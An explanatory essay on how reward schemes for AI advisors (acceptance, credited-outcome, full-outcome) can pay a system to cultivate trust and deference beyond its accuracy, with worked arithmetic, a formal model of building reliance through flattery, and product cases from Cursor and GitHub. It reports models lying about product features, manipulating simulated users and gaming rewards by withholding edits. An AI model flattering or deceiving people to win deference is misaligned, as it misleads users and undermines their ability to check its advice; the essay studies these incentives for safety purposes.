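# How an AI advisor can gain by cultivating trust and deference

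## The setting: an AI advisor whose reward depends on what people do

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends actions but does not carry them out, so it affects the world only when people follow its advice. Suppose a clinic uses one to plan treatment for chronic back pain. A doctor enters the patient's history, the system recommends physiotherapy over surgery, and the doctor and patient decide what to do. Six months later, the clinic records how much pain the patient still has, and the developer uses that record to score the recommendation. An assistant that recommends investments, or one that tells a garage whether to repair or replace a gearbox, could learn from its results in the same way.

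Because the advisor's reward depends on what people decide to do, it can score higher in two ways. Its recommendations can improve, or people can come to follow them more readily than their accuracy justifies. Theorists have modelled the incentive for the second in some detail. There is much less evidence that any deployed system deliberately pursues people's trust for this purpose, and modelling the incentive does not show that a system acts on it.

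### What a reward is

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output. In reinforcement learning, the procedure scores many outputs and adjusts the model's internal settings so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Saying that a reward creates an incentive for some behaviour means only that the behaviour raises the score, so training tends to favour it. It doesn't imply that the model represents this fact or aims at anything.

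Chat assistants are often rewarded based on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses like it more likely. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that this method has a weakness because people now take relationship troubles and hard decisions to these systems, and on such matters the answer a person wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them best in the long run.

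Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured a gap of this kind. They trained small open language models as shopping, restaurant and course advisors. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the true features of three products and the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and rated the service. The researchers also scored the true value of the choice as zero if the customer bought nothing, minus one if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, and otherwise a number that rose towards one as the price approached that of the cheapest suitable product. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction climbed while true value fell below zero. One model told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had it, when neither did.

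The remedy was to let the simulated customer see how the purchase turned out before rating the advice. Satisfaction and actual value then rose together, and models trained this way also did better in a separate study with human participants. Training used simulated outcomes, which avoided the wait for real ones, but the experiment gives a clear reason to score advice on its consequences.

### Why developers turn to delayed results

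Reinforcement learning has worked especially well on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a formal proof or running code against tests. Many open-ended medical questions have no comparably easy check, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med*, because an answer may be partly correct or incomplete, or may contain an error with clinical consequences. Financial services have the same problem. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) develops one response, which is to turn a small, fixed amount of expert judgement into a marking scheme that software can apply to any number of answers.

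A marking scheme still rewards what experts expect to work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) objects to all methods of this kind, because an expert who grades health advice before anyone has tried it can't take its consequences into account, and a model that learns from those grades cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would take the reward from the world instead. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's wearable devices over many months and learns from some combination of resting heart rate, sleep and activity. This makes sense for the back-pain clinic, where six months of recovery is better evidence than a specialist's first impression. However, their very broad list of usable signals includes not only health metrics and exam results but also sales, visits and likes, which record how people responded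 to a system but not whether they ended up better off.

Forecasting is the clearest case of learning from later results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about events that had already happened, while hiding all news published after the forecast date. They rewarded the model using a scoring rule that, on average, gives the best score for honest probabilities. On 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. This score is the average squared error of the model's probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

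Much of this success depends on the outcomes being independent of the model, a condition that Turtel and colleagues state. For example, no forecast in their data decided an election. An advisor can affect the outcome, because a patient who accepts its recommendation of surgery has the surgery. The clinic then never learns how that patient would have done with physiotherapy. *Future-as-Label* therefore shows that late results can teach a model to predict, but not that they can teach it to advise.

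*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a system closer to the clinic's, although its advisee is another AI system. The researchers pause an agent partway through a task and have the advisor write an analysis with advice. The agent then continues, and the advisor's reward depends on whether the agent completes the task successfully. An advisor trained with one agent also improved three other agents. But the researchers kept the agent's parameters fixed, whereas a human advisee remembers past consultations and treats later ones differently.

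Outcomes that arrive late are hard to connect to their causes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that medical results are both late and confounded, and that returns on investments arrive over time. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had language models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In 323 of the simulated quarters, customers who received short deliveries cut their orders over the following weeks. The models wrote down the connection in 69 of those quarters, and in 12 of those 69 they also extended protection to every customer within three days. These models made the purchases themselves, whereas an advisor's results also depend on what a person chooses to do, which adds further uncertainty.

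One way to shorten the wait is to reward an early sign of the result. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), researchers working on Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, use a model that reads a finished conversation and predicts whether the user will come back. They treat return visits as one part of the reward, not as its objective. They include them because a user who leaves cannot benefit and because engagement on Ash correlates with improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. That is a sensible defence, but training could weaken the correlation by finding ways to bring people back without helping them.

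### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for describing a person's side of the relationship come largely from research on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for an advisor means how often the person acts on its advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, which shape intentions and then actions such as reliance. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and a doctor with a full waiting room may accept a recommendation she doesn't much trust.

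Scrutiny is the checking a person does before acting on a piece of advice. Deference is following advice because of who gives it, without weighing its content. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who moves from scrutiny to deference. The driver asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right, and stops checking. A year later the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's destinations are the same as before, and the directions may be no better than on the first day.

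Whether such a change is a mistake depends on the quality of the directions. Lee and See say trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system when its capabilities don't justify it. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, and it leads to disuse, in which people reject help that would have been good.

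One case of misuse involved the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is less dramatic and easier to overlook. For example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Two finer aspects of calibration are resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a patient trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one almost equally. Trust is specific to the extent that it varies with the function being performed. A doctor with highly specific trust might accept an assistant's advice on drug doses but question its advice on surgery, if its record is better on doses.

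A person can trust an advisor as much as its overall accuracy warrants and still make poor decisions in individual cases. If an advisor is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person follows it in 80 cases chosen at random, that person will on average follow 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones. Another person who also follows 80 recommendations might pick exactly the 80 that are right. Both rely on the advisor equally often, but only the second shows calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A person cannot achieve this without scrutinizing the advice or having some other clue to which cases are doubtful.

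### The person between the advice and the result

The clinic's score can now be written as simple arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of patients who follow the advice, *a* the chance of a good recovery for those who follow it, and *b* the chance for those who do what they would have done anyway. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the overall chance of a good recovery is

*b* + *r*(*a* − *b*).

If *b* is 50 percent, *a* is 70 percent and four in ten patients follow the advice, the overall chance is 58 percent. Improving the recommendations so that *a* rises to 80 percent would raise it to 62 percent. So would persuading six in ten patients to follow the existing recommendations. If no patients follow the advice, even perfect recommendations add nothing to the score.

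In this example the extra followers also gain, because the advice is better than what they would have done otherwise. If *a* were below *b*, they would lose and the overall score would fall too. Other scoring methods protect followers less, since a developer may reward acceptance itself, good results only where the person followed the advice, or good results in every case.

Oberman builds a formal model on the same mixture, in which the person follows the message with some probability in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman uses it to challenge an old assumption in AI safety, that a system which can only talk is safe because people can ignore it. Being free to ignore advice, Oberman argues, "is a property of a single exchange", whereas how much of the advice a person follows can drift over a long relationship. The model leaves out the possibility that people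 use advice without deferring to it. For example, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a route that is neither the recommended one nor the one they had planned. A measure that counts only compliance would miss that benefit.

People are more willing to take advice from an AI system than to let it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 participants three AI advisors and a set of everyday moral dilemmas. Participants chose none of the advisors 12 percent of the time when asked which they would consult on a new task, and 38 percent of the time when asked which they would allow to act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the difference suggests that a system can gain influence as an advisor over people who would refuse to let it act for them.

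An advisor that aims only to be accurate may still do little good. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studies experts who reach their own judgement before seeing the machine's. The advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert and the expert accepts it, but experts sometimes reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. The paper cites a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people with AI assistance did worse than they could have done alone.

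Wolczynski and colleagues' design estimates how likely a given expert is to accept a contradiction, and it selects advice that is both accurate and convincing enough to be worth the expert's time. It can also withhold advice. Persuasiveness is a legitimate part of being useful here, and it stays honest because the system persuades through its reported confidence, defined as the estimated chance that the advice is correct. If reported confidence could rise without accuracy, the same objective would reward the system for sounding sure.

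### Deference to a good doctor

Deference is not bad in itself. A patient with a competent doctor usually cannot read the scan, and would probably do worse by second-guessing every prescription. Lee and See note that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it is in most of medicine. If the patient follows the doctor more readily after five years because the treatments have kept working, the patient has learned that the doctor is reliable. This is earned credibility, meaning deference that rests on the doctor's reliability and would shrink if the doctor became less reliable.

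The same patient might become just as compliant because the doctor is charming and never mentions the treatments that failed, even though the prescriptions are no better than before. Manufactured deference is deference that an advisor's conduct raises beyond what its reliability supports. Both good and mediocre doctors can produce it. A warm manner is not always a trick, since it may get a frightened patient to take a medicine that works.

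People may defer more to an AI advisor because its advice has improved or for some other reason. The clinic's records are not enough to tell which if they show only that reliance rose from four patients in ten to six in ten.

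## Which rewards pay an advisor for being followed

Whether extra reliance raises the advisor's score depends on what the clinic counts. If it counted accepted recommendations instead of recoveries, extra reliance would raise the score even if the patients' backs did not improve.

The concern that training could produce manufactured deference rests on four premises:

1. The advisor's reward rises when people rely on it more, even if its advice stays the same.
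2. People can come to rely on an advisor more without its advice getting better.
3. Training can reinforce the outputs that bring this about.
4. Nothing else in the reward offsets the gain.

If all four are true, training favours outputs that raise reliance beyond what the advisor's accuracy supports. A particular system may still not produce them if the training run is too short for them to emerge, or if giving better advice is an easier way to score higher.

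### What each premise needs

The formula for the clinic's recovery rate applies to any reward. If *F* is the average reward when people follow the advice and *N* is the average when they don't, the overall average is *N* + *r*(*F* − *N*). This grows with reliance, *r*, only if *F* is larger than *N*.

Under acceptance reward, *F* is 1 and *N* is 0, so more reliance always means more reward. Under credited-outcome reward, *F* is the chance that the advice turns out well and *N* is 0, so more reliance means more reward for any advisor that is sometimes right. Under full-outcome reward, *F* and *N* are the person's chances of a good result with and without the advice, so more reliance means more reward only where following the advice helps.

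These averages have to cover only the cases where the person's behaviour changes. If someone already accepts most of the good advice and rejects most of the bad, the advice they still reject is mainly bad. An advisor whose advice is excellent on average could therefore harm that person by winning more deference.

Reliance can rise without better advice only if people respond to something besides reliability, and there is good reason to think they do. Park and colleagues review research in which an AI system's confidence and explanations affect whether people follow it, and people who agree with its conclusion scrutinize its reasoning less. Wolczynski and colleagues note that reported confidence influences whether people accept advice but doesn't necessarily make accepting it appropriate.

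Oberman builds this premise into a model that separates the action a message recommends from the reliance it builds. A message can recommend what the person already planned to do and still make them more willing to follow the next one, for instance by flattering them. A safeguard that measured only how much each message changed the person's behaviour would miss this added reliance.

Training can reinforce outputs that cultivate trust and deference only if the model sometimes produces them and the reward depends on how a real or simulated person reacts. If a program scores each recommendation against a known right answer, there is no reaction to influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that training a system to maximize a signal gives it an incentive to influence the source of that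 signal by any available means. The models trained in the paper learned to do this with simulated users.

For a reward to reinforce a behavior, the behavior's effect must also occur before scoring ends. A confident tone can make a person more likely to follow the recommendation it comes with, so even a reward for single answers can reinforce that tone. Greater reliance next month matters only if the reward covers that period.

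The last premise fails if the penalties for over-reliance exceed the advisor's gains from it. A developer might deduct points when people follow bad advice, or employ raters who mark down flattery. Users may also penalize the advisor by leaving after bad results, although that requires repeated consultations.

### One hundred decisions under three rewards

A hypothetical advisor makes recommendations on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 70 of them. Because each decision has only two possible answers, a person who overrides the advice ends up with the right answer exactly when the advice was wrong.

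Three users each receive 100 recommendations, 70 of them right. The first checks the advice before acting. She follows 80 recommendations, 64 of them right, and overrides 20, 14 of them correctly, so she makes 78 good decisions. The second follows every recommendation and makes 70 good decisions. The third overrides 20 recommendations at random. He follows 56 right recommendations, and 6 of his overrides happen to be right, so he makes 62 good decisions.

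Each reward gives one point per case that it counts:

| User | Acceptance reward | Credited-outcome reward | Full-outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the advice, overrides 20 times | 80 | 64 | 78 |
| Overrides 20 times at random | 80 | 56 | 62 |
| Defers every time | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Only full-outcome reward is higher with the checking user than with the deferring one. The rewards differ only because of the 20 cases in which the checking user overrides the advice. If she deferred in those cases too, the advisor would gain 20 points under acceptance reward. Under credited-outcome reward it would gain 6, because it was right in 6 of them. She would do better in those 6 cases and worse in the other 14, so she would make 8 fewer good decisions overall, and full-outcome reward would fall by 8 points.

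Credited-outcome reward gives no points for bad advice, which can make it look safe, but it also gives none when a user avoids a mistake by overriding the advisor. An override can therefore never raise the reward. Suppose a user overrides the advisor 20 times and is right in *k* of those cases. The reward is then 50 + *k*, while the number of good decisions is 50 + 2*k*. Even if all 20 overrides are right and the user makes 90 good decisions, the advisor earns 70 points, the same as it earns from someone who never checks anything. Credited-outcome reward does have some merit, since it is higher for the checking user than for the random one.

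A deduction for bad results can change this. If the advisor also loses one point each time a user follows wrong advice, it earns 48 points from the checking user, 40 from the deferring user and 32 from the random one. The order is the same as under full-outcome reward, and each figure is 30 points lower. If the deduction is less than about 0.43 points, the advisor again earns more from the deferring user than from the checking one.

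This repair works neatly because there are only two possible answers. A patient who rejects surgery might choose physiotherapy, an injection or nothing, and the results can be very different. Credited-outcome reward with a deduction would score all of these choices as zero. Full-outcome reward would distinguish between them, but the clinic would have to find out how patients fared after rejecting its advice, and some will have gone elsewhere. This gives a developer a practical reason to settle for credited outcomes.

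Full-outcome reward also gives the advisor credit for 14 good decisions that the checking user made by rejecting its advice. This removes the incentive to win her over in those cases, since the advisor gets the same credit for a good result whether or not she followed its advice.

### When more deference helps

The user who overrides at random does better by deferring. His good decisions increase from 62 to 70, and all three rewards rise. Full-outcome reward should rise here, because 14 of his 20 overrides were wrong. In a yes-or-no setting like this one, a person gains from giving up their overrides whenever fewer than half of them are right.

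A reward for independence would be a poor substitute. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could accept an AI suggestion or attempt the problem themselves. Participants without a bonus accepted the suggestion without attempting the problem 50.5 percent of the time. A fixed bonus scheme cut this to 13.0 percent, and a variable one cut it to 19.9 percent. The bonuses reduced reliance on the AI where humans do better than it does, as intended, but also where it does better than humans.

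An advisor can also use trust to benefit the people it advises. In the simulations of *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), a system that learned to plan over a long period kept workers' trust and used it to improve their health. A system that planned only two steps ahead scored lower for most types of simulated worker, and when workers started with poor health and little trust, their health and trust both declined. The long-term planner has a reason to maintain deference because its recommendations help the workers. Real workers may not respond like the simulated ones.

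The example also leaves out the effort of checking. The checking user makes 8 more good decisions than the deferring user. If she has to check all 100 recommendations to do so, and the effort of each check outweighs 0.08 of the value of a good decision, she would do better to defer. A full-outcome reward that counts only good decisions would still be higher when she checks.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes this effort in the reward. In its model, a person either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem alone subtracts a further λ. If the person is right with probability *a* alone, they should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold for someone who is always right alone is 75 percent.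 It is then reasonable for that person to defer to a system that is wrong a quarter of the time, because the effort saved makes up for the errors.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on something close to full-outcome reward. People judged whether a person or an AI system wrote a short text, using a machine-written list of features to look for. The researchers collected 21,263 of these judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3 percent of the time. They used the judgements to train a simulator that predicts what people decide after reading a text and its list. They then rewarded the language model when the simulator predicted a correct decision, whichever answer that was.

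In a new experiment, people using the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time. That was 8 to 12 percent better than with other training methods, including one that rewarded the model for its own correct verdicts and one that trained on an AI judge's preferences. Shu and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier methods that choose explanations to get people to agree with the AI. They also cite a study in which people gave the worst ratings to the decision aid that helped them most.

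This task is easier than most advising in two ways. The researchers knew who had written each text, so they could score every decision immediately. They also left the model's verdict out of the explanations to keep people from simply accepting it. The experiment is good evidence that training on people's final decisions can improve those decisions. It is weaker evidence about an advisor that makes recommendations, because people in the experiment had no recommendation to defer to.

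### Where full-outcome reward still fails

Full-outcome reward protects people only as well as the recorded outcome reflects what matters to them. The clinic might score each patient after four weeks instead of waiting six months. Some treatments bring quick relief without lasting recovery, so some bad advice will look successful at four weeks.

In the 100-decision example, suppose that all 30 wrong recommendations look like successes when the clinic scores them, and that it scores everything else correctly. The deferring user then appears to have made 100 good decisions, and the checking user, who followed 16 of the wrong recommendations, appears to have made 94. Full-outcome reward favours the deferring user, even though she did worse. This reversal happens whenever more than four in seven of the wrong recommendations look like successes. The clinic can therefore score every patient's outcome,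 including those of patients who reject the advice, and still create the incentive it wanted to avoid.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* points out that changes in well-being arrive late, so developers often train on more frequent signals, such as engagement or how helpful an answer seems. When these signals record a person's reaction to the advisor, as many do, a reward meant to track full outcomes partly becomes an acceptance reward again.

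A substitute measure can mislead even when the developer has the right goal. Bansal and colleagues trained their models on the expected value of the final decision, calculated from the model's own stated probabilities. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, their simpler model's expected value rose, but the value calculated from whether its recommendations were right fell from 0.8 to 0.765. They first suspected the training algorithm, but the mismatch persisted when they searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified data.

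The other failure would remain even if the clinic could measure outcomes perfectly. Suppose the advisor persuades the random overrider to defer by praising his judgement whenever he agrees with its advice. He goes from 62 good decisions to 70, and full-outcome reward rises by 8. It would have risen by the same amount if the advisor had shown him its record and he had sensibly concluded that he should defer, because the reward depends only on his decisions, whatever his reasons.

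Explaining which recommendations are doubtful could do better still. If this let him choose his overrides as well as the checking user does, he would reach 78, a gain of 16. Full-outcome reward therefore favours the more useful approach when training can find it, but praise may be easier to learn than a good account of the advisor's own weak points.

The user's reasons for deferring matter when the advisor's reliability changes. Suppose the clinic starts using the advisor for a new kind of decision, on which it is right only 40 times in 100. A user who defers because of praise makes 40 good decisions, whereas he would have made 44 by overriding the advice 20 times at random. Credibility earned through the advisor's record would have shrunk as that record got worse. Full-outcome reward falls too, and further training might correct the problem, but only after people have followed the bad advice.

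### Products that learn from acceptance

The clearest example of acceptance reward in a deployed product is the Tab feature of the code editor Cursor. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Cursor trains the model on these decisions, as Jain (2025) describes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The system handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases an updated model, records which suggestions users accept, and has the data for the next training step within about two hours.

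Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

So the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for factors such as the suggestion's size.

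This amounts to one point for every acceptance, minus a quarter point for every suggestion shown. In the 100-decision example, where the advisor always gives advice, it would earn 55 points from the checking user and 75 from the deferring one. The 20-point gap is the same as it was without the deduction. The deduction penalizes the advisor when a user rejects its advice, which is often the right response to a bad suggestion, but not when the user accepts bad advice.

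The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Better suggestions and fewer doubtful ones are enough to explain this result. Jain's account doesn't indicate that the model made programmers less careful. A programmer can also run the code and delete it minutes later, which makes over-reliance easier to notice than it is in a clinic.

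However, such a reward also favours advising only what people will accept. Other developers get a similar effect by filtering suggestions after training. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion before the editor displays it. The network was right 92.2 percent of the time on a dataset with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

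Whether a suggestion is worth showing depends on how much time it would save as well as on its chance of being accepted. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. A suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is greater than the time the programmer spends waiting for and reading it, divided by the time saved by accepting it. If waiting and reading take 5 seconds and acceptance saves 20, the threshold is 25 percent. If acceptance saves 200 seconds, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent, so a suggestion that is unlikely to be accepted can still be worth showing.

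Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the full rule because the times were too hard to predict. Their best estimate of reading time explained only 13 percent of its variation. They instead used the chance of acceptance, which they could estimate well. They acknowledge that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, and that acceptance rate stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

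The difference could be serious in the clinic. A patient might be 20 percent likely to accept advice to give up a job that involves heavy lifting. Under Jain's illustrative numbers, giving this advice has an expected reward of −0.05, so the advisor gets more reward by leaving it out, however much it would help the patient. Recommending a treatment that the patient already wants has a much higher expected reward.

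Rewarding acceptance can also lead an advisor to break its advice into small, safe pieces. A programmer is more likely to accept the first line of a solution than all of it, because there is less that could be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score partial solutions to 164 programming problems. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the highest-scoring suggestion for over 60 problems was no more than the first fifth of the remaining code. When nothing had been written yet, the model did not favor short suggestions. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, so part of the effect may come from patterns in Copilot's suggestions.

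Copilot's developers reached a similar conclusion from experience. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says they originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short and simple suggestions. They now also measure how many accepted characters remain in the programmer's code. This is closer to credited-outcome reward because it depends on what happens after acceptance, but it still gives no credit when a programmer rejects a suggestion and writes something better.

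Developers can also select for acceptance without using it as a training reward. For a feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub trained its model with a separate AI grader that judged the quality of each suggestion. It then tested the most promising versions on real users and compared how often people accepted or hid the suggestions. GitHub tried nearly thirty versions over one summer and released none. The version it released in November showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions and had a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate. Choosing among versions this way applies much weaker pressure than rewarding every suggestion, but it favours the same behaviour.

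Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, a coding agent that makes edits itself rather than only advising. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The reward penalized bad edits but not missing ones, so asking a question was always safer. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. An advisor whose reward penalizes rejected advice but not silence has a similar reason to withhold advice.

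## When building reliance pays off over repeated advice

Cursor's agent gained immediately from its clarifying questions, but an advisor that cultivates trust and deference gains later. Its current answer becomes slightly less useful, while the user becomes slightly more likely to follow the next one. The advisor gains overall only if later rewards outweigh the initial loss. That can happen when a patient consults the clinic's advisor thirty times over two years and the advisor's reward depends on all thirty consultations.

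Oberman's model, published in August 2026, gives exact conditions under which building reliance is worthwhile. Reliance works like capital in the model. Building it through messages gives up some reward, but it brings in extra approval for as long as it lasts, though it may wear away. The conditions describe the policy that collects the most reward over the whole relationship. Whether training would find that policy depends on how the developer credits rewards to messages.

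### How reliance grows and fades

In the model, reliance *r* is the share of a person's actions that follow the advice, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who always complies. It changes after every round:

*r*′ = (1 − δ)*r* + η(1 − *r*)

Here *r*′ is reliance in the next round, δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is the growth rate of reliance produced by the message just sent. η multiplies 1 − *r*, the part of the person's behaviour that the advice doesn't yet direct, so growth slows as reliance approaches 1. With a growth rate of 0.01 and no fading, one message raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, but from 0.8 only to 0.802.

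In each round the advisor either answers or cultivates. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and has a growth rate of zero. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering, slightly less useful, and has a positive growth rate. The advisor's reward is the user's approval in that round:

*q* + α*r*

The first term, *q*, is the approval that the content earns. A plain answer earns the maximum, and a cultivating message earns *c* less. The second term is the approval that comes from reliance itself. Oberman includes it because a user who already defers will second-guess the same answer less and rate it higher. So a cultivating message lowers approval by *c* once, but each unit of reliance it adds raises approval by α in every later round.

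### The patience threshold

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rounds count. A point of reward in the next round counts as γ points now, a point two rounds away counts as γ² points, and so on. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 20 rounds.

Suppose that reliance doesn't fade. A cultivating message sent at reliance *r* adds η(1 − *r*) to it, which adds αη(1 − *r*) to approval in every later round. The weights on those rounds, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, sum to γ/(1 − γ). The message therefore pays for itself if

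αη(1 − *r*) × γ/(1 − γ) > *c*.

In Oberman's main example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1 and η is 0.01. The first cultivating message raises approval by 0.01 in each later round, so it makes up for its initial loss of 0.1 only if the weights on those rounds sum to more than 10. At a discount factor γ of 0.9 they sum to 9, so plain answers score higher. At 0.95 they sum to 19, and the message gains 0.19, almost twice the initial loss. The gain equals the loss when γ is 10/11, or about 0.909. In general, this threshold is *c*/(αη + *c*).

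The inequality also determines when cultivation stops. At a discount factor of 0.95, one more cultivating message returns 0.19(1 − *r*), which falls to the cost of 0.1 when reliance reaches 0.474. In general, this threshold is 1 − *c*(1 − γ)/(αηγ). If reliance starts at zero, it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ after *n* cultivating messages and first passes 0.474 at the 64th. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to cultivate for 64 rounds and give plain answers from then on.

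The advisor does all its cultivating at the start because delay wastes rounds in which the added reliance could have earned approval. Sending a cultivating message one round earlier means taking its loss, *c*, sooner, which sets the advisor back by *c*(1 − γ), or 0.005. It also adds a round of extra approval, worth 0.0095(1 − *r*), where *r* is reliance. The gain exceeds the loss while reliance is below 0.474.

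Under this policy, approval is a misleading measure of how helpful the advice is. If a plain answer to a new user earns 1 point, a cultivating message earns less than 1 for the first eleven rounds. Reliance then passes 0.1, and a cultivating message earns more than 1. After 64 rounds a plain answer earns 1.47, although it is no more helpful than at the start. A developer who watched only average approval would see a brief dip followed by a long improvement. Over the whole relationship, the discounted gain is modest, about 1.2 points on a total of 20.

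Changing only the discount factor in the same example, and starting from zero reliance, gives these results:

| Discount factor | Sum of weights on later rounds | Cultivating rounds | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | 14 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 229 | 0.90 |

The reward and the user are the same in every row. Oberman concludes that the length of a relationship and the advisor's memory matter to safety as much as the model's own dispositions, which evaluations usually test. The paper therefore examines memory resets and limits on reliance as safeguards.

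Economists know this pattern of investing first and collecting later from markets where changing supplier is costly, and a firm may charge little to win customers and more once it has them. Oberman also compares the model with Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, in which past consumption builds a habit that raises present consumption. In that theory the consumer does the planning and impatience promotes addiction, whereas in this model the advisor's reward is maximized and the advisor's patience promotes dependence in someone else.

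Fading can remove the incentive to cultivate reliance entirely. If a share δ of the added reliance disappears each round, the advisor gains less from the message, and the threshold rises to *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)). With the numbers above and a fade of 5 percent a round, the threshold is 0.952, so an advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 would only answer and never cultivate. With a fade of 10 percent or more, cultivation is never worthwhile, however patient the advisor. The time between consultations therefore matters. Someone who asks an assistant for advice every morning has little time to drift back to their own judgement, whereas a patient who sees the clinic's advisor twice a year has months.

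When an advisor benefits from cultivating reliance even though it fades, it may have to keep cultivating forever to maintain that reliance. Oberman has no general proof for this case but computed the best policy for four sets of numbers. In one, with a growth rate of 0.1, a fade rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to cultivate in every round, and reliance settles at two thirds.

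### How much the assumptions matter

Much of the argument depends on the approval bonus, α, which Oberman assumes instead of deriving. Without it, cultivation would never yield more reward than repeated advice at any discount factor below 1. The earlier formula for an average reward, *N* + *r*(*F* − *N*), gives a rough estimate of α. Each unit of reliance adds *F* − *N*, the difference between the average rewards when people do and don't follow the advice, and this difference can be used as the value of α.

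Under acceptance reward the difference is 1, as in Oberman's example. Under credited-outcome reward it is 0.7 for an advisor that is right 70 percent of the time. If the other numbers stay the same, the patience threshold rises to 0.935, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the advisor stops cultivating reliance after 29 rounds, when reliance is about 0.25. Under full-outcome reward the difference is 0.2 in a clinic whose advice raises the chance of recovery from 50 to 70 percent. The threshold rises to 0.98, so at a discount factor of 0.95 the advisor does best with plain answers. The choice of reward therefore still matters over a long relationship, because it determines how much the advisor gains from each unit of reliance.

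The rate at which reliance grows depends on the kind of message, not on whether the advice turned out to be right. Oberman chose this deliberately, so that the guarantees hold whatever the quality of the advice, but it leaves out the important fact that people also come to rely on advisors that give them good answers. If plain answers also build reliance, at half the rate of cultivating messages, then a cultivating message adds only the difference between the two rates. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first one returns about 0.087, less than its cost of 0.1, and plain answers are best throughout.

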